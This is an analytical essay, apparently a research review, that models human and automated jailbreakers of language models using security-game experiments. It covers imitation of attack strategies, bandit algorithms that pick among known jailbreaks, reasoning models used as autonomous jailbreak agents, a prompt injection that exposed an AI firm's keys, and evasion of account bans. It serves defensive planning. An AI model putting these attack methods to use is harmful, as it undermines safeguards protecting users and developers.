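### Copying reported successes

An imitator chooses what other people say has worked. One simple version of the rule is

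$$q_i=(1-\mu)b_i+\mu\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

where μ is the share of choices people make by copying, *rᵢ* is the number of reported successes for option *i*, and *bᵢ* is the probability that someone would choose it independently.

A strategy's number of successes depends on how often people try it as well as how well it works. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the most popular strategy produced roughly 4,900 successes, while the one with the highest success rate produced only about 600 because far fewer attempts used it. If participants had announced every success, someone who copied strategies in proportion to those reports would have been about eight times as likely to choose the popular strategy as the more effective one. Imitation could therefore sustain the pattern that quantal response can't explain. But it wouldn't explain how the strategy first became popular, and participants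 may not have seen each other's results.

Better evidence of copying comes from a 2023 online game in which players wrote prompts to protect their own virtual bank accounts and to attack other players' accounts. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports that attack strategies "went viral". Most players began with direct requests, then moved to one role-play, and later to a trick that exploited an unusual word. Players also copied strategies from successful attacks on their own accounts and combined them.

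An imitation model predicts that a defence can look strong for weeks and then suddenly fail against almost everyone after one person posts a working prompt. Fitting the model requires knowing what each attacker had seen before each attempt, and this information is usually missing. Without it, it is hard to tell whether two people who use the same idea copied it or thought of it separately.

### Jailbreakers have no complete menu

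The denominator in the quantal response formula sums over every option available to the attacker. This makes sense in the treasure game, where the attacker sees all eight targets on the screen with their rewards and coverage. A jailbreaker's options are all possible texts, and any given person knows almost none of the useful ones. SUQR and prospect theory have the same limitation. *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017) cites a review of learning models in behavioural game theory, which concluded that most of them also assume full information.

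A fixed menu of attacks is a reasonable assumption for someone who only uses published templates. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) studies an automated attacker of this kind, which learns by trial and error which of 70 known jailbreaks to use. On some well-defended models, it raised the success rate by around 40% over the strongest single jailbreak. The best choices often weren't the obvious ones, so even an attacker with a fixed menu may not know the payoffs.

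One fix is to model what attackers know separately from how they choose. Suppose that everyone knows the templates with payoffs of 0.4 and 0.1, but only 20% of attackers know the one with a payoff of 0.6. If attackers choose with λ = 5 among the templates they know, the best template gets 14% of choices, the second 70% and the worst 16%. A tester who fitted quantal response to these choices, assuming that everyone knew all three templates, would estimate λ at about 0.3. The attackers would then look almost random, even though they choose quite well among the templates they know.

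If people choose at random, a tester should expect little change when the best template is posted on a popular forum. If they haven't heard of it, its share rises from 14% to 69% as they learn about it. Models of search and imitation may therefore suit jailbreakers better than standard quantal response, because they describe how people learn about an option.

### Different causes can produce the same choices

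Suppose a log shows that attackers used the three templates equally often. They may have chosen at random, which corresponds to λ = 0. They may have wanted a funny reply or status among friends, and all three templates may have served that purpose equally well. Or each person may have known only one template. The log alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this identification problem.

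The second metro experiment shows how easily λ can be misinterpreted. Players who moved between stations on at least 70% of their turns had an estimated λ of 0.07, while those who moved on at most 10% had 1.28. The frequent movers earned less, but they may have been exploring or bored with one station, and either would have given the same λ. The average λ also rose over 50 turns, which Dehghani Abbasi and colleagues interpret as players becoming more rational. Players who had only learned more about the patrols would have produced the same rise.

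In SUQR, doubling λ and halving all three weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimated only the weights. Their results therefore can't show whether players were careless or cared little about the rewards.

Contest rules add goals that are easy to leave out of a model. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, participants tried to find the shortest successful prompt, so they had a reason to continue after succeeding. Some teams in the email contest studied by Abdelnabi and colleagues sent messages that weren't attacks, to see how the defences reacted. Counting these messages as failed attacks would make the teams seem less rational than they were. In *Tensor Trust*, some attacks on lower-ranked players had to avoid vowels, which would look strange to anyone who didn't know the rule.

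An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could show half the participants a complete list of templates with their success rates. If people use weaker templates because they don't know which work best, this group should switch to the best one. Researchers could also vary the payment for a success, which should matter more to people who want the money than to people playing for fun. Harmless targets, such as a password, would be enough for both tests.

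### What the existing logs could test

No published study appears to fit any of these choice models to logs of people jailbreaking language models. Yu and colleagues scored every participant's attempts, but used the scores to compare experts with novices rather than to model participants' choices. Game-theoretic work on jailbreaking, such as Han and Zhu's, has assumed an attacker who always optimises. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) identifies a similar gap in research on deceiving attackers of cyber-physical systems (computers that control machinery), where quantal response had not been evaluated despite its success in physical security.

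Several existing logs are detailed enough for a first attempt, although most come from games and injection contests:

| Log | Useful contents | What it could test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf (Pfister and colleagues) | 279,675 prompts, grouped into sessions, with randomly assigned defences | Stopping rules and learning | Quitting may have nothing to do with the defence |
| Tensor Trust (Toyer and colleagues) | 126,808 attacks, with times and the identities of attacker and defender | Imitation | The rules of the game restricted some attacks |
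| Email contest (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | 461,640 submissions, with times, team identities and how far each email got | Learning from partial success | Teams mix several people's choices, and some messages were only probes |

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) describes a contest to get unsafe pictures from image generators, which is closer to jailbreaking than a password game is. The contest recorded the prompts people tried as well as those they submitted, so a researcher could study the narrower question of when people consider a result good enough to submit. The 214 participants made a median of 7 attempts, a mean of 57 and a maximum of 7,161.

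HackAPrompt, a large prompt injection contest from 2023, is harder to use. According to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), its 589,331 practice entries can't be traced to individual users. The 7,332 final submissions can be, but they leave out most of the search. However, a sample of the practice file printed in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) has columns for the time and a session identifier, so researchers may be able to reconstruct at least some sessions.

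A researcher would first have to group the prompts into families, because no two people type the same text. The results could depend on how broad those families are. The models should then predict the next choice of people whose data were not used to fit them, using only what those people could have known at the time.

Tensor Trust provides the most direct test of imitation because its log records earlier attacks on each player's account. If people copy, they should become more likely to use a strategy after losing money to it. Quantal response with a fixed, fully known menu of strategies predicts no such change. If players also become more likely to use a strategy after seeing it fail against them, that would suggest that they had lacked the idea and were not simply copying what had worked.

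## What security-game experiments found about defending against people

A model of how attackers choose is useful to a defender only if a defence built on it works better against people. Researchers have tested this in security games, where a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and people choose which one to attack. In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling its security staff with software based on such games, and that software assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

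Most of the experiments use the treasure game that produced SUQR's weights. Its eight gates imitate the airport's terminals, and three of them have guards. If a gate is guarded with probability 0.59 and has a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, attacking it earns 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 ≈ 1.5 points on average. The defender has separate payoffs, so the defender can lose many points at a gate that is worth little to the attacker.

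### How the perfect-rationality defence failed

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested the airport's method on 218 people, who played 2,960 games. In the main experiment, engineering students started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents per point. With one set of payoffs, the defence that assumed a perfectly rational attacker should have earned the defender 0.39 points per game. The defender instead lost 2.19 points per game, because only 5 of the 40 students who saw the exact guard probabilities chose the door the method predicted.

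The researchers' own method, COBRA, defends against any choice within a few points of the attacker's best one. It can also allow for people's tendency to assume every door is equally likely to have a guard. One version of COBRA lost only 0.33 points per game with the same payoffs. Even Maximin, this game's version of the minimax defence, would have lost at most 1.63. However, with another set of payoffs and full information, the perfect-rationality defence did significantly better than all the other defences.

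In 2011, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues introduced BRQR (best response to quantal response) in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*. BRQR places guards to get the best average result against attackers who follow the quantal response model. The extended study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), compared ten defences on seven sets of payoffs. At least 80 online workers played each game, for 50 cents plus a cent per point. BRQR did significantly better than Maximin on all seven sets, better than the perfect-rationality defence on six, and better than COBRA on about five.

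Yang and colleagues printed the guard probabilities and the players' choices, so one can work out what happened in a single case. These are the defender's results for one set of payoffs, with 90 players:

| Defence | Average points per game | Average at the defender's worst gate |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Maximin | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| COBRA | 0.1 | −6.0 |
| BRQR (λ = 0.76) | 1.3 | −3.9 |

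Under the perfect-rationality defence, all eight gates were worth about one point to an attacker. The method assumes that an indifferent attacker will pick the gate that is best for the defender. That was gate 2, where the defender would have averaged 5.8 points, but only 10 of the 90 players attacked it. Another 24 attacked gate 8 and 7 attacked gate 6, both of which were unguarded. The defender lost six points for each attack on gate 6.

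These players gave up almost no expected payoff, so their choices are poor evidence of irrationality. The defence failed mainly because it relied on attackers to break ties in the defender's favour. Across all the games, players passed over the target with the highest expected payoff in about 67% of choices, but some of those choices lowered their expected payoff very little.

BRQR made gates 2 and 4 clearly the best choices for an attacker, at about 3 points each, and 35 of the 90 players attacked one of them. The defender did well at both. In exchange, BRQR left gate 6 weak, and two players attacked it. Someone who wanted to hurt the defender and didn't care about points would have attacked gate 6.

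### MATCH limits the damage from mistakes

BRQR needs a good estimate of how people choose. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a defence in 2012 that does without one. Their method, MATCH, first finds the attacker's best target and the result *γ* that the defender can count on there. For every other target *t* that might lack a guard, it then requires

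$$\gamma-U_d(t)\ \le\ \beta\,\bigl(U_a^{*}-U_a(t)\bigr)$$

where *U<sub>d</sub>(t)* and *U<sub>a</sub>(t)* are the expected payoffs to the defender and attacker at *t*, and *U<sub>a</sub>\** is the attacker's payoff at the best target. With β = 1, an attacker's mistake can't cost the defender more than it costs the attacker. This rules out the disaster at gate 6, where the attacker lost nothing by switching from gate 2 and the defender lost nearly 12 points. Setting β to zero gives the same worst-case protection as Maximin, and a very large β gives the perfect-rationality defence.

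Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR in 104 games, far more than anyone had tried before. The 363 online players received $1.50 plus 15 cents for each point they earned in a small sample of their games. In the 100 games with new payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and BRQR in 6, and there was no significant difference in the other 52. BRQR's quantal response model also described the players badly, with a statistical test rejecting its predictions in 83 of the 100 games.

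The researchers had used a λ of 0.75 in every game, so they tested whether BRQR would do better with a better estimate. They fitted λ separately to 15 of the games that MATCH had won, and the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. When 41 people played against the new defences, MATCH still did significantly better in eight games and BRQR in none. This was a hard test for BRQR, because it included only games BRQR had already lost. But λ varied this much even though the games shared the same screen, rules and kind of player, which is a further reason not to borrow a value from elsewhere.

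MATCH still relies on an assumption about people. It lets the defender lose more when the attacker makes a larger mistake, which makes sense only if large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Quantal response makes the same assumption and uses a precise formula for how much rarer they are.

### A better model recovers the lead

Nguyen and colleagues replied in 2013 with a defence built on SUQR, in which attackers weigh guards, rewards and penalties separately. Their study involved 547 people and 11,102 games. They compared the SUQR defence with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs, under several conditions:

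| Players and game | SUQR significantly better | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with MATCH improved using SUQR | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The result in the top row is the opposite of the earlier one, even though the weights were learned from only 33 players. But the gains were often small. The SUQR defence had the higher average in 16 of the 22 games, but in half of those the gap was less than 0.4 points, on payoffs that ran from −10 to 10. The researchers also chose payoffs for which the competing methods placed their guards differently, so a typical game would probably show a smaller difference.

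When Nguyen and colleagues used SUQR to choose β and to measure the attacker's mistakes, MATCH did almost as well as the model-based defence. This suggests that much of the model-based defence's advantage came from knowing how people choose, which a robust defence can use too. If so, having good data matters more than choosing between modelling and robustness.

The 24-target games show how quickly such data go out of date. Although the players were still online workers, weights from the smaller game gave a smaller advantage. New weights from 388 choices restored most of the advantage.

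### The test with intelligence experts

Online workers playing for small sums may be easier to predict than real attackers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts played games with the same 22 sets of payoffs, against guards placed using weights estimated from the online workers' choices.

The experts chose better than the online workers, with a higher expected payoff in 34 of 44 comparisons. Nine of those differences were statistically significant, while the workers were significantly ahead in one comparison. The experts' estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the workers, but this difference is small. If one target is worth a point more than another, quantal response with these values predicts that experts will prefer it 71% of the time and online workers 68%.

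Against the experts, the SUQR defence did better than the perfect-rationality defence in all 22 games, and significantly better in 19. This is the dispute's strongest evidence against assuming perfectly rational attackers, because the model was fitted to data from a different population and still worked against experts. Developers therefore can't dismiss behavioural models as describing only amateurs.

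The comparison with MATCH was much closer. The SUQR defence had a higher average in exactly half of the games, down from 16 of 22 with online workers. This shift more likely happened because the weights fitted the experts less well than because there were fewer players. Having fewer players makes significant results rarer, but it doesn't explain why the averages moved towards an even split. Nguyen and colleagues estimated new weights from the experts' choices, but had too little access to the experts to test a defence based on those weights.

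The experts are also imperfect stand-ins for attackers. They knew about security, but they had no more at stake than the other players and had never attacked this defence before.

### When attackers come back

In the experiments described so far, each choice was separate from the others. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers in five rounds over several weeks. Nine rangers protected a park of 25 squares, and a map showed players how likely each square was to have a ranger. For each defence and park layout, an average of 38 people completed all five rounds. They earned an average of $7.60 each.

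Players learned from their results. After a success, 75% attacked a similar square in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. Chance decided where the rangers were, so the outcome must explain some of this difference. Differences between players may explain some of it too, because cautious players chose safer squares, so they succeeded more often, and they may also have been more likely to stick to one kind of square.

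The defender also learned, using each round's attacks to fit a model for the next. All participants faced Maximin in round one, and in round two all the established behavioural defences did significantly worse than Maximin would have. In one layout, the SUQR defence lost 5.26 points per attack, compared with 0.18 for Maximin. In another, it needed all five rounds to make up its early losses.

Kar and colleagues blame the data's lack of variety rather than its quantity. Under the maximin strategy, players had seen only a narrow range of guard probabilities, so their choices gave little idea of how they would react to probabilities outside that range. An early version of the model even predicted that guards would attract poachers. A defender who believed this would have left some squares permanently unguarded. The researchers prevented the error by letting the model distort probabilities, as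 in prospect theory.

Their own model, SHARP, makes a kind of square more attractive after attacks on it succeed, and less attractive after they fail. It estimates the appeal of untested squares from similar ones. It also limits the effect of these adjustments in early rounds by multiplying them by

$$d=\frac{1}{N-r}$$

where *N* is the number of rounds and *r* the number already played. With five rounds, *d* rises from 0.25 after the first round to 1 after the fourth. SHARP did better than the other behavioural defences in every round after the first, although in round two of the layout above it lost 0.10 points per attack, barely less than Maximin. The discount depends only on the round number, so a defender who had collected four rounds of very similar data would trust them too much.

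Maximin is a safer starting point than the perfect-rationality solution when the defender knows little about the attackers. Yang and colleagues suggested that a real deployment could start with settings close to the perfect-rationality solution, which they call conservative, and adjust them as data came in. But in the table of gates above, that solution had one of the two worst results at a single gate.

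*Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* (2016) combines a model with worst-case protection. It puts a range around the model's predictions and finds a defence that does well even if the truth is the least favourable value in that range. This is attractive when data are scarce, but the range has to be wide enough to include the truth. Kar and colleagues tested a defence designed for the worst of several fitted models, and it still lost to Maximin in round two, presumably because all of those models were fitted to the same narrow data.

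### Evidence from wildlife parks

Poaching offers a test outside the laboratory. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park record snares and other signs of poaching, and researchers have used these records to predict where poachers will go next. Prediction is harder here than in a laboratory game because the park has many possible targets and rangers miss some attacks.

The behavioural models from the laboratory were poor at predicting real attacks. Ford's *Real-World Evaluation and Deployment of Adversary Attack Prediction Models* describes a comparison of 41 models in 193 variants. CAPTURE, the most advanced model in the quantal response tradition, sometimes predicted attacks almost everywhere. Decision trees, which sort places by yes-or-no questions, did much better, and a combination of them scored 3.5 times as high as CAPTURE. Rangers could also understand the trees, whereas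 CAPTURE needed hours on a computing cluster and its results were hard to interpret.

Rangers then spent a month patrolling where the decision trees predicted poaching. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) reports that the rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares that poachers had not yet set. Ford reports ten times the usual rate of findings. The comparison was with past averages, so part of the increase could be due to luck or to searching places that rangers had seldom visited. In a later five-month controlled trial, rangers found more snares in areas with higher predictions.

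These trials are good evidence that defenders can predict real attackers from past behaviour. They don't show that a model of bounded rationality is the best way to predict them, or that the patrols reduced poaching overall.

### How far the results apply to jailbreaking

The perfect-rationality defence failed partly because the payoffs weren't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, that defence is the same as Maximin, so it guarantees the defender a minimum expected payoff whatever the attacker does. Yang and colleagues left out the earlier study's one zero-sum game for this reason, and because the deployed systems weren't zero-sum either. Models of jailbreaking such as Han and Zhu's treat the game as zero-sum. Under that assumption, a developer who prepares for the best attack shouldn't expect losses like those at gate 6.

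A behavioural model may still improve the defender's average result. Judging by how Nguyen and colleagues generated their payoffs, about two of their 22 games were zero-sum or nearly so, and the SUQR defence beat the perfect-rationality defence in those too. Jailbreaking also isn't really zero-sum, since a hobbyist may value a funny answer that does the developer almost no harm.

Jailbreakers also don't see a complete list of their options, as players of the treasure game do. SUQR predicts how people choose among eight visible gates, and these experiments don't show that it could predict which new prompt someone will think of. It is more likely to be useful for predicting choices from a short list, such as which chatbot to attack or which popular template to paste.

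Players got one attack per game and lost points if it failed, but a jailbreaker can usually try again within seconds. Repeated attempts weaken any defence that leaves a gap on the expectation that few people will choose it. Two of the 90 players (2.2%) attacked BRQR's weak gate. Someone with a 2.2% chance of choosing that gate on each of 18 independent attempts, the median number on Crucible, would have about a one in three chance of finding the gap. Jailbreakers also share what they find, whereas each player in these games chose alone.

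The money at stake was small, often a few cents per point. People with more to gain might think harder or longer about each choice, and the test with experts doesn't rule this out because it changed the players' skill but not their stakes. A developer may also lack the data it needs, even with millions of logged conversations, because, like a ranger, it sees only the attacks that somebody detects and only the reactions to safeguards it has already used.

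Security games most closely match how developers allocate the time of human reviewers and safety researchers, which is limited, much like the number of guards. A filter can check every message, so protecting one subject doesn't usually mean leaving another open. For allocating staff time, the experiments support using a behavioural model to set priorities, together with a MATCH-style limit on the harm any neglected weakness could cause. That limit matters most after a major change to the safeguards, when the old data may no longer predict what attackers will do.

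## How copying and automation make ordinary attackers stronger

Each player in the security games searched alone and by hand, but a jailbreaker can copy a template that somebody else found or have a program search. This is the main objection to modelling attackers as limited, because impatience, forgetfulness and poor first guesses make a person bad at searching but hardly matter if that person doesn't have to search.

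### From one discovery to thousands of users

When a skilled person finds a template and posts it, everyone who pastes it has roughly the finder's success rate until the developer blocks it. The damage depends on how long discovery, spread and repair each take. All the numbers in this timeline are invented:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A developer releases a model with new safeguards |
| 10 | A skilled person finds a template that works 60% of the time |
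| 14 | The template reaches a public forum, and 200 new people a day start trying it once each |
| 24 | The developer blocks the template |

Over ten days, 2,000 people try the template and 1,200 succeed. If each had instead made 15 attempts of their own, with a 0.1% chance of success each time, only about 30 would have succeeded. One discovery has multiplied the number of successful attackers by 40 without making anyone better at searching.

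With *n* new users a day and a success rate of *s*, the number of successful copiers is

$$n\,s\,(t_{\text{repair}}-t_{\text{spread}})$$

where the times are in days since the release. If the repair comes before the spread, there are no successful copiers. Real templates may also gain users faster as they become popular. If ten people used a template on the first day and the number of new users doubled daily, 10,230 people would have used it after ten days, but only 310 after five.

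Making a model harder for experts to break also protects it from copiers in the long run, because somebody will probably look for a new template after each repair. If discovery always takes 10 days, spread takes 4 and repair takes another 10, a public template works on 10 days out of every 24, or 42% of the time. A stronger defence that stretches discovery to 60 days would reduce this to 14%. If discovery still took 10 days, blocking each template within two days of its publication would reduce it to 13%.

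Someone who copies a jailbreak won't always succeed as often as the person who found it. They may insert a harder request, and the template doesn't give them the knowledge to use the answer. Some public jailbreaks are also less serious than they first appear. In June 2026, Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, examined a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that the company concluded some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and the rest contained only publicly available information.

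Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks also includes ease of copying. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for availability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so publishing a jailbreak can make it more severe.

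### Learning which template works best

Someone with a long list of published templates still has to choose between them. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts tries to find the best one without wasting too many coins. Here the machines are 70 known jailbreaks, and the payout is a harmful answer.

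Testing every jailbreak on all 9,036 practice requests would take more than 632,000 queries. A bandit program tries only one jailbreak on each request and learns from the result. In outline, one of the algorithms, EXP3, chooses jailbreak *i* with probability

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\eta G_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta G_j}}$$

where *Gᵢ* estimates how many successes the jailbreak would have had if the program had used it every time, and η sets the speed of learning. This is the quantal response formula with experience in place of known payoffs.

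The program estimates *Gᵢ* by dividing each success by the probability of choosing that jailbreak. At the start, when each has a one in 70 chance, a single success counts as 70. This makes up for the times the program tried other jailbreaks. As the totals diverge, the program increasingly picks the jailbreaks that have worked.

The researchers then tested what the programs had learned on 1,239 new requests and 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best algorithm succeeded 97% of the time on average when it could try five jailbreaks on each request. That figure includes many requests that didn't need a jailbreak, since the models gave harmful answers to about 44% of all requests when asked directly.

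Learning helped most where the popular jailbreaks failed. On a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model from OpenAI, one learning algorithm succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% for a jailbreak that was among the best on other models. After the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks, several of the algorithms still succeeded about half the time, while choosing at random succeeded about 20% of the time.

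The paper concludes that its results confirm the concern about non-experts, but no non-experts took part. Its simulated attacker has 70 jailbreaks ready to run, an AI model to judge the answers, and about 9,000 practice attempts. The median Crucible user made 18 attempts, too few to try each jailbreak once. Without the practice phase, success fell sharply for every algorithm that saw only one result per request.

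However, one person can do the practising for everyone else. A program that practised on a mid-sized Gemma 3 model succeeded 87% of the time on a larger one, only two percentage points less than when it practised on the larger model itself. Someone could do this on their own computer, where no developer can watch, and publish the results for others to copy.

There is much less evidence about commercial chatbots. In a small test on Grok, a program that had practised on a Llama model succeeded 21% of the time, and the results varied with the settings and the time of day. The study shows what a non-expert could do with borrowed code against weakly defended models, but it doesn't measure how many people do this.

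### Reasoning models as jailbreakers

An attacker may not need a list of templates. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as attackers. They gave each one general instructions and a harmful goal, then let it talk to a target model for ten turns without further help. The tests covered nine target models and 70 harmful requests.

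The reported success rate of 97.14% means that at least one attacker got an answer with the highest harm grade from at least one target for 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success even if 35 of the 36 attacker-target pairings failed. Pooling the results this way makes the attackers look stronger than any one of them was, as it did for the crowd in the injection contest run by Nasr and colleagues.

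Results varied widely between models. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker an answer with the top harm grade on 90% of the requests, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Even in cybercrime, where the attackers did best, only 7.89% of the targets' replies received the top grade. This figure understates the attackers' strength because they usually began each conversation with harmless messages.

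Two control experiments suggest that the attacking models made a difference. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave answers of the most harmful grade more than 4.28% of the time. With a non-reasoning model as the attacker, 4 of 900 replies received that grade, though the researchers tried only one such model.

Some of the automated attackers behaved like satisficers. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped pressing after one harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target or began defending against the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. Automating the search therefore doesn't guarantee anything close to a best response.

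ChatGPT refused to write jailbreaks for participants in Yu and colleagues' study, but Hagendorff and colleagues show that other models will write them when given the right instructions. They refined these instructions through extensive pretesting, which an ordinary user probably wouldn't do. But only one person has to do this work, because others can copy the instructions as easily as a template.

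The targets were models from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are out of date. The researchers also ran a small test of a simple defence, adding an instruction to every incoming message that told the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. Only 5 of DeepSeek-R1's 900 messages then produced a jailbreak. The researchers left open how much this defence would reduce the target's usefulness.

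### How success grows with cheap repetition

The crudest way to automate is to send thousands of small variations of the same request. Earlier studies described the results with a power law, in which the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts is proportional to

$$N^{-\nu}$$

If the exponent ν is fixed, each doubling of attempts removes the same fraction of the remaining requests, so a short test is enough to predict the result of a long attack.

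In September 2026, Biroli reported that the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. Doubling the attempts reduces the number of requests that still fail by about 7% at first, but by 75% later. A tester who extended the early trend would badly underestimate how many requests a program could break by continuing to try.

Biroli attributes the drift to differences between requests. Each request has a barrier *E* and succeeds with probability e⁻ᴱ on each attempt, and the barriers roughly follow a bell curve. The fitted values for two Qwen models imply that about 5% of first attempts succeed on either one. After 100 attempts, about 97% of requests would have succeeded at least once on the smaller model but only 63% on the larger one, where the barriers vary much more. A hobbyist who tried once would therefore miss a large difference between the two defences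 that a persistent program would reveal. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the variations for each.

Many of these successes weren't real jailbreaks. People checked a sample of the smaller model's answers and considered only 14% of those flagged by the main automatic judge to be harmful. Sending thousands of variations gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. The exponent still drifted under a stricter judge, so the finding doesn't depend on these errors. However, all the models were small, and no outside filters or account bans interrupted the attack.

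### What real misusers automate

Reports from Google and Anthropic show that malicious users had automated a great deal by late 2026, mostly the supply of accounts and the work they wanted the model to do. The reports show little sign that these users had automated the search for jailbreaks.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who got help from Gemini by telling it to act as a security expert and inventing a harmless purpose. Google calls this technique simple. One group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts, but used them to analyse known software flaws and test ways to exploit them. As of May, Google had seen no breakthrough against the core security of the leading models. By November, Google described a growing move from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents.

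Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI agents to rewrite its malware. The agents checked whether security software had detected the malware, then rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Automated red-teamers use a similar loop against language models, so anyone who can build one for malware could probably build one for jailbreaks.

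In the case that best combines copying with automation, a Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to plant instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed its access keys. The attacker repeated the method against about thirty AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. The attacker also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all failed.

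Other misusers dealt with refusals by hand. The operator of a propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants. Claude refused, so the operator settled for attributing claims to anonymous sources, much as Simon's satisficer would.

Copying was common too. Some influence operations reused the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and one operator was preparing a course to teach the method. The underground service Xanthorox, like Kriminal.ai, sold access to someone else's jailbreak. Google found that Xanthorox's supposedly independent model ran on jailbroken commercial models.

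These reports are weak evidence about how many attackers automate their search. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. Neither company would see someone practising on a downloaded model. Automation was rare among hobbyists on Crucible, but those records end in March 2025. An AI agent can now write the script for a hobbyist, so the share who automate is probably higher today.

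### Bans, monitoring and fast repairs

Developers can make repeated attempts expensive again by closing accounts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *b*. The chance that one account ever succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p+b-pb}$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account banned, a program that keeps trying until it is banned has a 29% chance of success. Without bans, it would eventually succeed. Bans have much less effect on a hobbyist who stops after 18 attempts, lowering the chance of success from 30% to 21%. Bans therefore remove most of the advantage of persistence, as long as the attacker has only one account. With ten accounts, the program's chance rises to 97%.

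Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total includes bans for violations other than jailbreaking, such as using Claude from unsupported regions. Still, it suggests that many banned users could come back if new accounts were cheap.

Organised attackers can often use many accounts at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers using or trying out tools that register accounts automatically, get past phone verification and combine many accounts into one service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The laboratories wanted training data rather than jailbreaks, but a well-funded jailbreaker could use accounts the same way.

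Attackers can also steal access. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activity then appears to come from the keys' legitimate owner, so the attacker is harder to identify and to stop with a ban than a hobbyist with one paid account.

Copying makes monitoring easier, since hundreds of people pasting the same text stand out more than one person writing something new. Once the developer notices a template, the speed of the repair matters most. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a timeline for one repair. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the model. By 30 June, it had a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

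Copiers had almost no chance to use this jailbreak because the model was offline during the repair. Under the invented numbers from the earlier timeline, a public template that worked for those 18 days would have produced 2,160 successful copiers. Few developers would withdraw a model over every jailbreak. Anthropic says this one gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

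The new filter also flagged more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers the technique in Amazon's report. Shen and colleagues found that rewording can make a blocked prompt work again, so a tester would still need to try altered versions.

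## Dividing defensive effort between common and expert attacks

A developer who tunes safeguards only against the best possible attack can waste most of their effort if nearly all attackers paste jailbreak templates and each success does similar harm. But if experts' successes do far more harm than other people's, tuning for the best possible attack is close to right, even when experts are rare.

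### Splitting a fixed amount of effort

Suppose a developer's safety team has a fixed number of working hours. It spends a share *x* of them on blocking known templates and the rest on blocking bespoke attacks, which somebody writes for this particular model. Each kind of attack works 80% of the time if the team ignores it and never works if the team does nothing else. In between, success falls in a straight line:

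| Attack | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Template | 0.8(1 − *x*) |
| Bespoke | 0.8*x* |

A best responder knows *x* and uses whichever attack works better. When *x* is below 0.5, templates work better, so the team should spend more hours defending against them. When *x* is above 0.5, bespoke attacks work better, so the team should shift hours to those. The best split against this attacker is therefore *x* = 0.5, where both attacks work 40% of the time. If each success does one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.40 per attacker.

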